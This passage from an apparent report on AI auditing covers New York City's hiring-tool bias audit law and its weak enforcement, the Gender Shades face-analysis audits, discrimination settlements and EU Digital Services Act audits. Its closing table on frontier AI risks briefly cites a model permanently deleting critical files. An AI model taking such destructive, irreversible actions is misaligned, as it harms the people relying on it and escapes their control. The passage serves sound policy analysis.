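Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for evidence of compliance at 391 employers, about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to job seekers from 13. These findings don't show that the other 95% of employers broke the law, because an employer may not use a tool the law covers, or may send its notices by email.

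An employer may also have decided that the law does not cover its tool. The hospital chain's tool is probably covered, because nobody reads the résumés below the cut-off. If recruiters saw every résumé and gave the score the same weight as their own reading, the chain could argue that the law did not cover the same software. Outsiders cannot check such a decision, so they cannot tell from a missing audit report whether the employer had to publish one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

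Employers who do have a report may prefer not to publish it. Fines reach $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A published table of low ratios could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. This may partly explain why the published results look good. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 ratios in Wright and colleagues' collection exceeded 0.8. If employers with the worst results were the least likely to publish, that figure would make hiring tools as a whole look better than they are.

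Gerchick and colleagues searched for another year, until November 2024, and spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the reports. They collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for each tool and job as one audit. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 96%, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if even one is low. The low ratios all came from comparing racial groups or combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women alone.

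The reports were difficult to compare, even though they all used the same formula. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate. The auditors evidently used different comparison groups. The rule also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes very little of its own hiring. Several companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted reports on HireVue's tools that seemed to contain results from the same analyses.

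About 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of records of real applicants, which the rule allows when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. In at least one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. If the groups are large, random scores tend to give every group a ratio close to 1, however the tool scores real applicants.

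Some of these weaknesses come from auditors' poor access to data. The law binds employers, who typically lease their tools, but not the vendors who hold much of the data and software. In interviews with Groves and colleagues, auditors said they struggled to get the data they needed. They also worried that the law was so open to interpretation that bad actors could pick favourable data or comply in name only.

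### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was poorly equipped to enforce the law. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she described an "education-first" approach and said the department had not received a significant number of complaints.

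In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had found one problem when it examined the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same 32 companies, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

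The contrast between one and 17 is strong evidence that the city's checks were weak, but neither figure measures how many employers break the law. The 17 are potential problems that nobody has fully investigated. The 32 companies also came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that should have published one and did not.

The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026), but that low number is not reassuring either. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone helpline, 75% of their calls about such tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even with a working helpline, few applicants would know that software had rejected them or that the law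 covered it.

An effective regulator would therefore have to look for violations itself. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the department could act without a complaint and rarely did. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, check that employers renew their audits every year and seek technical advice more often. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up processes for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found.

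The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists automated decisions among the department's priorities. The test has not changed, and in July 2026 the department still listed the rule that took effect in July 2023. In *Local Law 25 of 2026*, the council ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May would create a city AI office with its own complaint portal.

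### Faults of scope and faults of enforcement

More funding for the department can fix only some of the law's weaknesses. The table separates problems that stricter enforcement could solve from those that would remain even if every employer fully complied.

| Problem | Would strict enforcement solve it? |
|---|---|
| Auditors do not test for age, disability or career breaks | No, because the law does not require it |
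| The scoring rate uses the median instead of the employer's cut-off | No, because the rule prescribes the median |
| An employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.33 | No, because the law sets no threshold |
| Pooled data hide an individual employer's results | No, because the rule permits pooling |
| Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies | Partly, because inspectors could check how recruiters use the scores, but an employer can still give them less weight |
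| Test data bear no relation to real applicants | Partly, because auditors must explain where the data came from, but the rule sets no standard of quality |
| Reports omit the date when the employer first used the tool (86% of audits) | Yes, because employers must publish it |
| An employer that the law covers publishes nothing | Yes, if inspectors look for such employers |

Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of what they found to rule-breaking, and most of the weaknesses they describe can occur in an audit that follows the rule. But a better formula would have achieved little while so few employers published anything. New York is therefore a poor test of narrow specifications in general, because the city chose a narrow harm and a measure that often failed to detect it, then barely checked whether anyone had applied the measure.

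Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Illinois doesn't require an audit, unlike New York City, which requires one but sets no legal criterion for judging the results. Connecticut's law, which applies from October 2027, drops compulsory bias audits and relies on notices to applicants and employees. It also lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test voluntarily and some freedom to choose a method that makes their AI look less biased.

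### Whether fairness needs a pass mark

Requiring everyone to use the same simple test has advantages. An employer cannot replace the test with a formula that suits its own tool, and a small company can afford it. If auditors apply it consistently, a regulator can compare vendors and follow one tool from year to year. Gerchick and colleagues could analyse 116 audits together only because the law had imposed a common measure.

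A pass mark of 0.8 would treat very different situations alike. A ratio of 0.8 can mean that 72% of women advance compared with 90% of men, a gap of 18 in every hundred applications, or that 4% of women advance compared with 5% of men, a gap of one. A pass mark also gives vendors a target, which they might reach by selecting the data or model that produces the best figures. Researchers call this "discrimination-hacking".

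A deeper objection draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour, who distinguished matters of fact, which people treat as settled, from matters of concern, which they still argue about. On this view, an impact ratio makes fairness look like a matter of fact. Two people can accept the same ratio and still disagree about whether a nursing assistant needs recent experience, or whether software should reject anyone before a person has read the application. No universal threshold can resolve those disagreements. An auditor who accepted this objection would ask carers, recruiters and patients what would be fair for this particular job.

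This is a good reason not to treat 0.8 as proof of fairness, but a weak reason not to require the calculation. If every employer negotiated its own definition, applicants could not compare employers, and a company could consult only people likely to agree with it. Leaving out the pass mark has not prevented misleading verdicts. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that announced tools had "passed" its standards even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

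A threshold can be useful even if it doesn't settle what is fair. Wright and colleagues describe the four-fifths rule as one under which a ratio below 0.8 creates a presumption that warrants further investigation. A city could require employers to explain any ratio below that level and publish the evidence that their selection criteria are relevant to the job. It would not issue certificates for ratios above it. To make the ratios comparable, the city would also have to specify the comparison group, require results at the cut-off the employer actually uses, and collect the reports in one public archive with the version number of each tool. Gerchick and colleagues recommend most of these changes, but they doubt that even all ten of their recommendations would make such audits effective.

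If the hospital chain hired in New York City, its auditor could calculate the city's ratios as well as run the test for carers. The ratios would let outsiders compare the chain with other employers. The chain would still judge the tool by its own criterion of nine tenths for qualified applicants with a caring gap, and would have to defend that figure to the carers.

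## Naming the change an audit should produce

If the hospital chain's tool fails its criterion of nine tenths, somebody still has to suspend or alter it, and recruiters have to read the applications it rejected, before any of those carers can get an interview. The brief makes the head of recruitment responsible for this and allows 30 days. But it gives no particular reason to comply, and it doesn't require anyone to find out whether carers do better afterwards.

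### From a finding to a change

The table fills in those two gaps and shows what can go wrong when any link between a finding and a change is missing.

| Link | The hospital chain's version | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The head of recruitment, who controls the cut-off and the staff | The chain and the vendor each wait for the other to act |
| Demand | Suspend the tool for nursing-assistant jobs and reread the rejected applications | The chain promises to "review its practices" |
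| Deadline | 30 days | The next round of vacancies closes before anything changes |
| Source of pressure | The auditor reports to the board, which publishes the result if the deadline passes | The head of recruitment can ignore the result at no cost |
| Check | Six months later, the auditor counts the qualified carers who got interviews | Nobody notices that recruiters are now turning the same people down |

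*Can AI be Accountable?* treats the sanction as essential, because a company that faces no consequences can refuse to answer questions or ignore the verdict. It lists updating the system as a further step, because the purpose is to improve future behaviour. A company can pay a fine without changing its software. Sanctions can also be mild. For example, the auditors of the hiring platform Pymetrics agreed to give the company 30 days to fix any faults before publishing them. Pymetrics passed, so the case provides little evidence of how well the threat of publicity works.

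Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that a team correcting a live system in a hurry has no time to retrain the whole model. The hospital chain's auditor could therefore set one deadline for suspending the tool and a later one for repairing it.

A company can also reject a finding if nobody settled the criterion beforehand. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, software used in the American criminal justice system to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly labelled a disproportionate share of Black defendants as likely reoffenders. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. Both claims can be true of the same data, so the developer could accept ProPublica's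 figures and still deny that anything needed to change.

The auditor also has to decide what kind of change would be enough. A better metric is the easiest change to produce. The hospital chain might raise carers' reported success rate by counting only those with gaps of less than two years, without interviewing any more of them. If the vendor removes the deduction from the product, future applicants benefit. If the chain withdraws the tool, recruiters read every résumé again, which ends the software's part in the harm but may bring back the recruiters' own prejudices. Carers whom the tool has already rejected need compensation, such as money or a late interview. A new rule against marking down career gaps would also cover tools the chain has not bought yet, provided someone enforces it.

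These changes can come very late. The Houston school district used a secret commercial formula to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores, and relied on the results when deciding dismissals and pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the formula produced its ratings. The teachers won in court, and the district stopped using the formula about a decade after introducing it. This protected later teachers but did not by itself restore the jobs or pay rises that others had already lost.

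### Gender Shades

Researchers seldom measure what an audit changed, but they did for *Gender Shades*, one of the best-known audits of face analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++) that classified the person in a photograph as male or female. Other developers could build these products into their own apps, so one fault could spread to many apps.

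Most faces in existing collections of test photographs were light-skinned (79.6% in one and 86.2% in another), so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type using a six-point medical scale, and the researchers combined the types into two groups, the three lightest and the three darkest. They labelled people as women or men from names, titles and appearance, using only two categories because the audited products did.

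In April and May 2017, the three products classified between 87.9% and 93.7% of all the faces correctly. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors. IBM's software misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. A company could still have quoted its overall accuracy as proof that its product was ready for everyone.

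The African portraits tended to be lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of comparable resolution and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's software made no mistakes on the men or lighter-skinned women there, but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

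The auditors borrowed their disclosure method from computer security, where researchers privately warn a company about a flaw before publishing it. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies a version of the paper that named none of them. They published the full results, with the companies' names, in February 2018. Because the paper named several competitors at once, each had to worry that the others would fix the problem first.

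### What changed at the companies

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same portraits (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions by then: IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. The second audit added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. The table gives the share of faces that each product misclassified.

| Product | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
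|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% | Not tested | 6.6% |

The last two rows can't serve as a control group, because there are no 2017 figures to show how fast Amazon and Kairos were improving. The companies were also not selected at random. The researchers added Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, which means the audit had influenced Kairos to some extent too.

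Other evidence makes it likely that the audit prompted or hastened the repairs. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. Accuracy improved most for the group the audit had highlighted, although there were almost no errors left to fix for lighter-skinned men. The case is weaker for Megvii, which said little in public, but the researchers looked only at English-language blog posts and American media. How much of the improvement would have happened without the audit remains unknown.

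The companies probably did not just train their software on the test portraits, because the auditors had not yet shared them. But the auditors had published enough detail for others to rebuild the collection. IBM tested its software on its own replica and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found, but it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. By Raji and Buolamwini's measure, IBM had roughly halved the error since 2017, whereas its own figure amounted to a tenfold improvement.

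In June 2020, during widespread protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM shut down its face recognition service and left the market. Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to the police until Congress passed a law. Campaigners, Amazon shareholders and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited *Gender Shades* in letters about the technology. Because the companies faced many other pressures, it is impossible to say how much the audit contributed to these decisions.

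The withdrawals addressed the objection to the police tracking faces at all. The repairs could not, although a more accurate product may save someone from a mistaken arrest.

### What happened after other audits

Few academic audits have had such visible effects. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic papers and found that their impact was often unclear and that they rarely included demands for concrete changes to systems or institutions. Even among papers about auditing itself, only 28.1% of abstracts mentioned "accountability", though that was twice the share for product audits.

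Birhane and colleagues also examined six kinds of audit work outside academia and judged that journalists had the most impact.

| Auditor | Examples of what followed | Source of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | The end of a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients | Publicity, followed by action from regulators or courts |
| Campaign groups | An injunction against algorithmic welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho | Lawsuits and campaigns |
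| Government bodies | A £12.7 million fine for TikTok over its use of children's data | Legal powers |
| Law firms | The reversal of an algorithm that graded A-levels, the English school-leaving exams | Legal challenges and petitions |
| Companies that commission reports on themselves | Reforms to some practices and promises of more | Requests from outside groups |
| Consultancies | Some influence on policy, otherwise mostly unclear | The client's wish to comply with the law or protect its reputation |

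The comparison between academic and journalistic audits is unfair to academics. Birhane and colleagues searched conference proceedings systematically, so their academic sample includes many obscure papers. For journalism, they looked at ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent outlets, whose successes are well known. They also left out general science journals such as *Science*, which published Obermeyer and colleagues' study of health care software.

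### Whether specific audits achieve more

Birhane and colleagues conclude from these cases that more specific audits have more impact. They argue that if auditors name the target, what they want and how the target should respond, the target is more likely to act and campaigners know what to ask for. They cite investigations by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), The Markup and the UK's data protection regulator as examples of this specificity.

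The argument is plausible, but the organisations in all three examples can also put pressure on their targets: the ACLU can sue, The Markup can embarrass a company in front of its customers, and the regulator can impose fines. Their power may explain both the results and the specificity, since a lawyer has to ask a court for a definite order. Birhane and colleagues read cases but did not compare specific and general audits by equally powerful organisations. They also acknowledge that impact is hard to detect and measure. It may appear only years after publication, and they counted outcomes as different as a fine and a news story.

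Some specific audits have achieved little. Harvey and colleagues found a precise fault in Amazon's shopping chatbot that engineers could repair, but Amazon had no obligation to respond. New York City prescribed an exact formula for hiring audits but didn't require any change to a tool that did badly, and it barely enforced the law. Facebook's civil rights audit had the opposite problem, because Congress and campaigners put pressure on the company but there was no agreed standard for what it had to do. A specific audit probably helps most when someone already has the power to insist on a change and needs to know which one.

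Birhane and colleagues found that ecosystem audits often define harms concretely and expect particular people or institutions to change, while their methods are broad and diffuse. Six of the 15 abstracts in this category mentioned interviews, workshops or other qualitative methods. Birhane and colleagues think an audit's success depends more on the choice of target, harm and goal than on the details of the testing. If so, the hospital chain's auditor would do better to spend an extra day agreeing on the demand with the head of recruitment than refining the significance test.

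### A general audit and some specific settlements

The consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue shows what can happen when an audit doesn't name the change it should produce. Within the scope that HireVue set, ORCAA examined assessments for graduates and other early-career candidates. According to Birhane and colleagues, critics found the result too general to support any specific allegation or demand for a remedy. HireVue later announced changes, including an end to facial analysis in its tools, but only after a campaign group filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. Critics also accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings.

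Lawyers have obtained much more definite results. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) analyses 15 American lawsuits, complaints and regulatory actions. One concerned SafeRent, which sells landlords a score for rental applicants. Applicants in Massachusetts claimed that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic people with housing vouchers, the public subsidies that help low-income tenants pay rent. They argued that it used credit histories but not the monthly income that a voucher guarantees the landlord. In a 2024 settlement, SafeRent agreed to correct the alleged fault by modifying how it scores applicants with vouchers, and to pay $2.28 million for people the old score might have harmed.

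In 2022, the US Department of Justice reached a settlement with Meta over the software that decides which Facebook users see housing advertisements. Meta paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054, a trivial amount for such a large company, but the technical terms mattered more. Meta had to stop using characteristics such as race and sex to target these advertisements, and to build a system that narrows the demographic gap between the users eligible to see an advertisement and those who actually see it. For example, if women made up half of the eligible users but only 30% of the viewers, the system would have to shrink that gap of 20 percentage points. A consultancy, Guidehouse, served as independent reviewer. The settlement therefore specified who had to make the change, what the change was, how to measure it and who would check the result, although a more balanced audience does not show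 whether the advertisements helped anyone find a home.

Regulators can also force a company to withdraw a system. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and its system once produced over 900 alerts in five days for a single stored image. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that false matches were especially likely for women and for Black, Latino and Asian customers. Its order banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years.

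These cases don't show that legal action usually works. Chien and colleagues warn that they could not find every enforcement action. A settlement doesn't prove wrongdoing, and some investigations clear the company. New York's financial regulator examined complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women, compared applicants with similar finances and found no unlawful discrimination. An audit specification should allow for that result and state what will count as a pass.

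Compensation requires a way to find the people harmed. In 2007, the insurer Allstate settled a claim that its prices discriminated by race, which it denied. It had no record of its customers' race, so it could not notify those who might have been entitled to a share of the settlement. The hospital chain could avoid a similar problem by keeping the contact details of rejected applicants until the audit is over.

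### What lawyers need from researchers

Chien and colleagues also identify gaps between academic research on discrimination and what investigators need. The most relevant gap concerns the search for less discriminatory alternatives. Under American civil rights law, a company can defend a practice that disadvantages one group if it shows that the business needs the practice. That defence fails if the other side can point to a less discriminatory practice that would serve the business equally well.

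Such alternatives are likely to exist, because developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate but treat groups differently. Researchers still lack an efficient way to search for them. The hospital chain's auditor only has to test whether the tool identifies qualified nursing assistants equally well without the deduction for gaps. If it does, the auditor can present the finding and the remedy together, and the vendor will struggle to argue that the deduction is necessary.

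The other gaps concern how bias passes from one score into another, how to measure a disadvantage in a way courts accept, how to investigate with incomplete company records, and how to proceed without data on race or sex. Academic methods often assume the researcher has all the training data, but an investigator may face a company that documents its work badly or deliberately withholds information. A method that needs full access will seldom support a legal demand.

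### Planning for change

*Impact Matters!* (2026) offers a way to plan for consequences before an audit begins. It describes the Impact-AI method, developed with Greenpeace and another campaign group for projects that claim to use AI for good. The auditors hold at least four interviews with a project's leaders, covering up to 218 questions. They then rate the project on 32 criteria, using a five-point scale from green to red.

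*Impact Matters!* uses a planning tool called a theory of change, an account of how an action should lead to a particular result and of the evidence for each step. The auditors ask the project's leaders for theirs, and the research team has written one for its own work. For the hospital chain, it might run as follows:

1. The auditor shows that the tool marks down gaps, and the head of recruitment accepts the result.
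2. The vendor removes the deduction.
3. More qualified carers score above the cut-off.
4. Recruiters read their applications and invite them to interviews.
5. More carers get jobs.

Writing out the steps makes it easier to see where the plan could fail. The chain might raise the cut-off after step 2, so step 3 never happens, or recruiters might reject the same applicants at step 4. Auditors who checked only as far as the vendor's new version would miss both failures.

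The researchers hope to derive demands for individual projects and, after enough audits, for whole groups of projects. They had completed two audits by January 2026 and planned to cover 15 projects in all, so there is little evidence yet of what the method can change. Project leaders have to agree to take part, and the method includes no penalty for a red rating, so it may work well only for people who want to improve.

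A theory of change can still start from the wrong goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, worry that auditors accept a system's objective as given and then certify that it pursues that objective fairly. Their example is the American health care software that predicted costs in place of medical need. They propose that audits of important systems also answer four questions:

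- **Who defined the problem?** The auditor records who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and what would happen without AI.
- **Who controls the system?** This covers ownership of the data and model, and whether the organisation can change supplier or shut the system down.
- **Who receives the benefits and bears the errors?** A system may save an office money by leaving applicants with more paperwork and appeals.
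- **Who can contest the decision?** The auditor checks that people can correct their data, reach a responsible official and get a timely remedy.

One objection is that auditors have no mandate to make policy. Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors should not replace legislators, courts or affected communities. But they argue that whoever set the objective has already made a policy choice, and that an auditor who treats the objective as a technical detail protects that choice from scrutiny. They want regulators to add the test to existing impact assessments and purchasing rules, mainly for systems that affect areas such as jobs, health care, welfare or policing.

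The reply is convincing about disclosure but less clear about what should happen next. The proposal sets no threshold for an unacceptable concentration of power, and an auditor could answer all four questions without requiring anyone to act. Naming who should act on each answer would help. For example, if the hospital chain's contract prevents it from inspecting the tool's scoring rules, the auditor could ask the purchasing manager to negotiate access before renewal. If nobody can explain why recruiters must not see low-scoring applicants, the auditor could ask the board to justify or end that policy.

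### When companies fix only what auditors measure

A narrow demand lets a company satisfy the auditor without addressing related harms. *Gender Shades*, which audited software that classifies faces as male or female, provides some support for this worry. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Better results at classifying men and women therefore did not guarantee fairness in other uses.

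A repair can also cause a new harm. To address the weaknesses that *Gender Shades* had exposed, IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs. The photographs had open licences, but the people in them had never agreed to help develop face recognition. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru, Buolamwini and colleagues, 2020) sets out five ethical concerns about auditing face software and warns auditors against adding to the harm a system already does.

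Vague demands would not have prevented any of this, because a company that will fix only what auditors measure is unlikely to fix more when the demand is less specific. Campaigners could also use the narrow test's figures to argue for restrictions on the whole technology, so its effects went far beyond the error rates it measured. It makes more sense to keep the demand narrow and make the later check wider than the original test.

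Suppose the hospital chain's vendor responds to the audit by cancelling the deduction whenever a résumé contains the word "carer". The tool might then meet the nine-tenths criterion, but it would still mark down people who had been off work through illness and carers who preferred not to explain their gap. An auditor who only reran the original test would miss this and approve the repair. Adding résumés with illness-related and unexplained gaps would reveal the problem, and the auditor could then ask the vendor to remove the deduction for everyone.

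## Broad audit duties for online platforms and frontier AI developers

Some laws start from broad risks, such as harm to children or elections, rather than from a complaint about one tool, as the hospital chain's audit did. They leave companies and their auditors to decide what to test. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes this approach to large online platforms. Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. One of those laws requires independent audits.

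### Systemic risks on online platforms

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), these companies must assess "any systemic risks" that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. They have to do this every year, and again before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article does not say how large a risk must be to count as systemic. It names four areas:

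- illegal content
- fundamental rights
- elections, public debate and public security
- gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

Article 35 of the DSA requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a company has identified. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* gives examples such as age checks, joining codes of conduct and prominent labels on synthetic media. Article 37 requires the company to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor also checks whether the company has met the DSA's other due-diligence duties and any commitments it has made under official codes of conduct.

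Some companies have not published everything they should. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) found no audit report from the shopping platform Temu or the pornography site XNXX as of December 2025. Only five of the seven platforms that had signed the code on hate speech included the results in their 2025 audit reports, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

### Following the risk to minors

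Several DSA provisions protect minors, and some are much easier to audit than others.

| Provision | What the platform must do | What an auditor could check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 34 | Assess the risks its service poses to minors | Whether the assessment covers minors and rests on evidence | Whether the platform reduces those risks |
| Article 35 | Take effective measures against those risks | Whether age checks work, and whether fewer children see harmful videos | Harms the platform never identified |
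| Article 28(1) | Ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors | The default settings on minors' accounts | Harm that occurs under good settings |
| Article 28(2) | Show no advertisements based on profiling to users it knows, with reasonable certainty, to be minors | The advertisements that a test account registered to a 14-year-old receives | Children who gave a false age, and influencers whom advertisers pay directly |

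The last provision comes closest to a testable claim. Suppose a video platform has a rule that removes every user registered as under 18 from its advertising profiles. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out how auditors must work, the audit would go roughly as follows:

1. The platform describes its controls to the auditor, with its past measurements and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. Here the control is the removal rule, and the benchmark might be that the rule works for 99.9% of registered minors.
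2. The auditor considers how likely the service is to break the law, how likely the platform's controls are to let an error or false statement through, and how likely the audit is to miss it as well.
3. The auditor writes down the criteria, using the information from the first step, and states how large an error would change the result.
4. The auditor tests the controls and analyses data on compliance. The platform may not interfere with the choice of samples, which should represent groups such as minors where that is appropriate.
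5. The auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", with a high but not absolute level of confidence.

The platform has considerable influence over the audit. It hires the auditor and must check that the auditor meets the law's independence requirements. The platform's own benchmark is the starting point for the audit criterion, and an auditor who thinks the benchmark is poor can add a remark and still give a positive conclusion. The auditor must always test the platform's controls, but has to test the algorithms directly only if there are reasonable doubts about compliance or the auditor thinks such tests are necessary.

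The auditor of the imaginary video platform could therefore read the removal rule, confirm the 99.9% figure and pass the platform without looking at any advertisements. A direct test would use two accounts that watch the same videos, one registered to a 14-year-old and one to an adult. If the younger account kept receiving advertisements for football boots after switching from football to cookery videos, the platform would probably be profiling a minor. The auditor would have to repeat the test many times, because the platform could also show such an advertisement by chance.

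The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty and then combines them into an overall opinion, which is negative if any one conclusion is negative. A platform with faulty transparency reports can therefore receive the same overall opinion as one that fails to protect children, so readers have to look at the individual conclusions. The 86-page report that X (2025) published on its own audit breaks down the conclusions by sub-article.

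After a negative or qualified result, the platform has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes what it will do instead. The European Commission can use the audit in its investigations and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law.

### How auditors interpret vague duties

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which appeared in late 2024. It compared how the auditors handled advertising to minors, advertising based on sensitive personal data, and the transparency of recommender systems. The auditors' methods differed significantly between platforms, and their examination of AI systems lacked technical depth.

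Some of the differences come from the law. It requires platforms to explain the "most significant" criteria behind their recommendations in "plain and intelligible language", but defines neither phrase, so platforms and their auditors have had to interpret them themselves. The audit rules also require relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence, but don't specify how much is enough.

The auditors also followed ISAE 3000, an international standard from the accounting profession. It offers five main ways of gathering evidence: inspecting records, watching a procedure, questioning staff, getting confirmation from third parties, and repeating a procedure themselves. These methods suit a payment system, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow unless somebody changes it. They are less suited to a video feed, which responds to each user and can behave differently within the hour.

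A company's explanations of its own system can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of accounts that had never commented on a TikTok video. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed them by claiming they had commented on similar ones. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok gives users explanations could have counted these as evidence of transparency.

The researchers propose adding tests in which simulated users interact with the platform, and work through an example on advertising to minors. Such tests would address the main weakness the researchers found, but would still require judgement. Research they cite shows that session length or test account settings can change the result. Their review covers only four services in the first year of audits, so it cannot show whether auditors have improved since.

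Solarova and colleagues accept that rigid standards might not suit very different platforms or keep up with changes in their algorithms, which is a reason to leave auditors some freedom. KPMG (2025) found in its own review that the 2024 reports were generally consistent in structure. That finding is compatible with the criticism, since two auditors can use the same headings and carry out very different tests.

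### When the regulator supplies the criterion

The phrase "a high level of privacy, safety and security" gave auditors little to measure until the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors on 14 July 2025. The guidelines came too late for some audits in the second yearly round, such as X's, which covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025.

A year later, the Commission relied on the guidelines in a case against TikTok. Minors on TikTok can make their accounts public, so even people without an account may be able to see their videos. The app can also recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) states the European Commission's preliminary view that these settings break the law. The Commission wants the videos of minors with public accounts to be visible by default only to TikTok users the minor has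 accepted.

This specific demand came from a very broad duty. An auditor could check the new default in minutes, although a good result would not show how many children had received fewer messages from strangers. The finding is preliminary, so TikTok can still contest it. The first auditors lacked a criterion like this one, set by someone other than the platform.

### Four kinds of risk from frontier developers

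The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the DSA's audit duty and Illinois's new one for frontier developers as part of a trend in which lawmakers no longer rely on companies to report on their own compliance. Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for such audits. They want auditors to cover four categories of risk, and they assessed how far existing policies and rules address each one.

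| Category | Example | Developers' own policies | California and New York laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Criminals use a model to carry out cyberattacks | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended behaviour | A model permanently deletes critical files | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | A thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works | Fully | Fully | Fully |
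| Emergent social phenomena | Users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Partly | Not covered | Partly |

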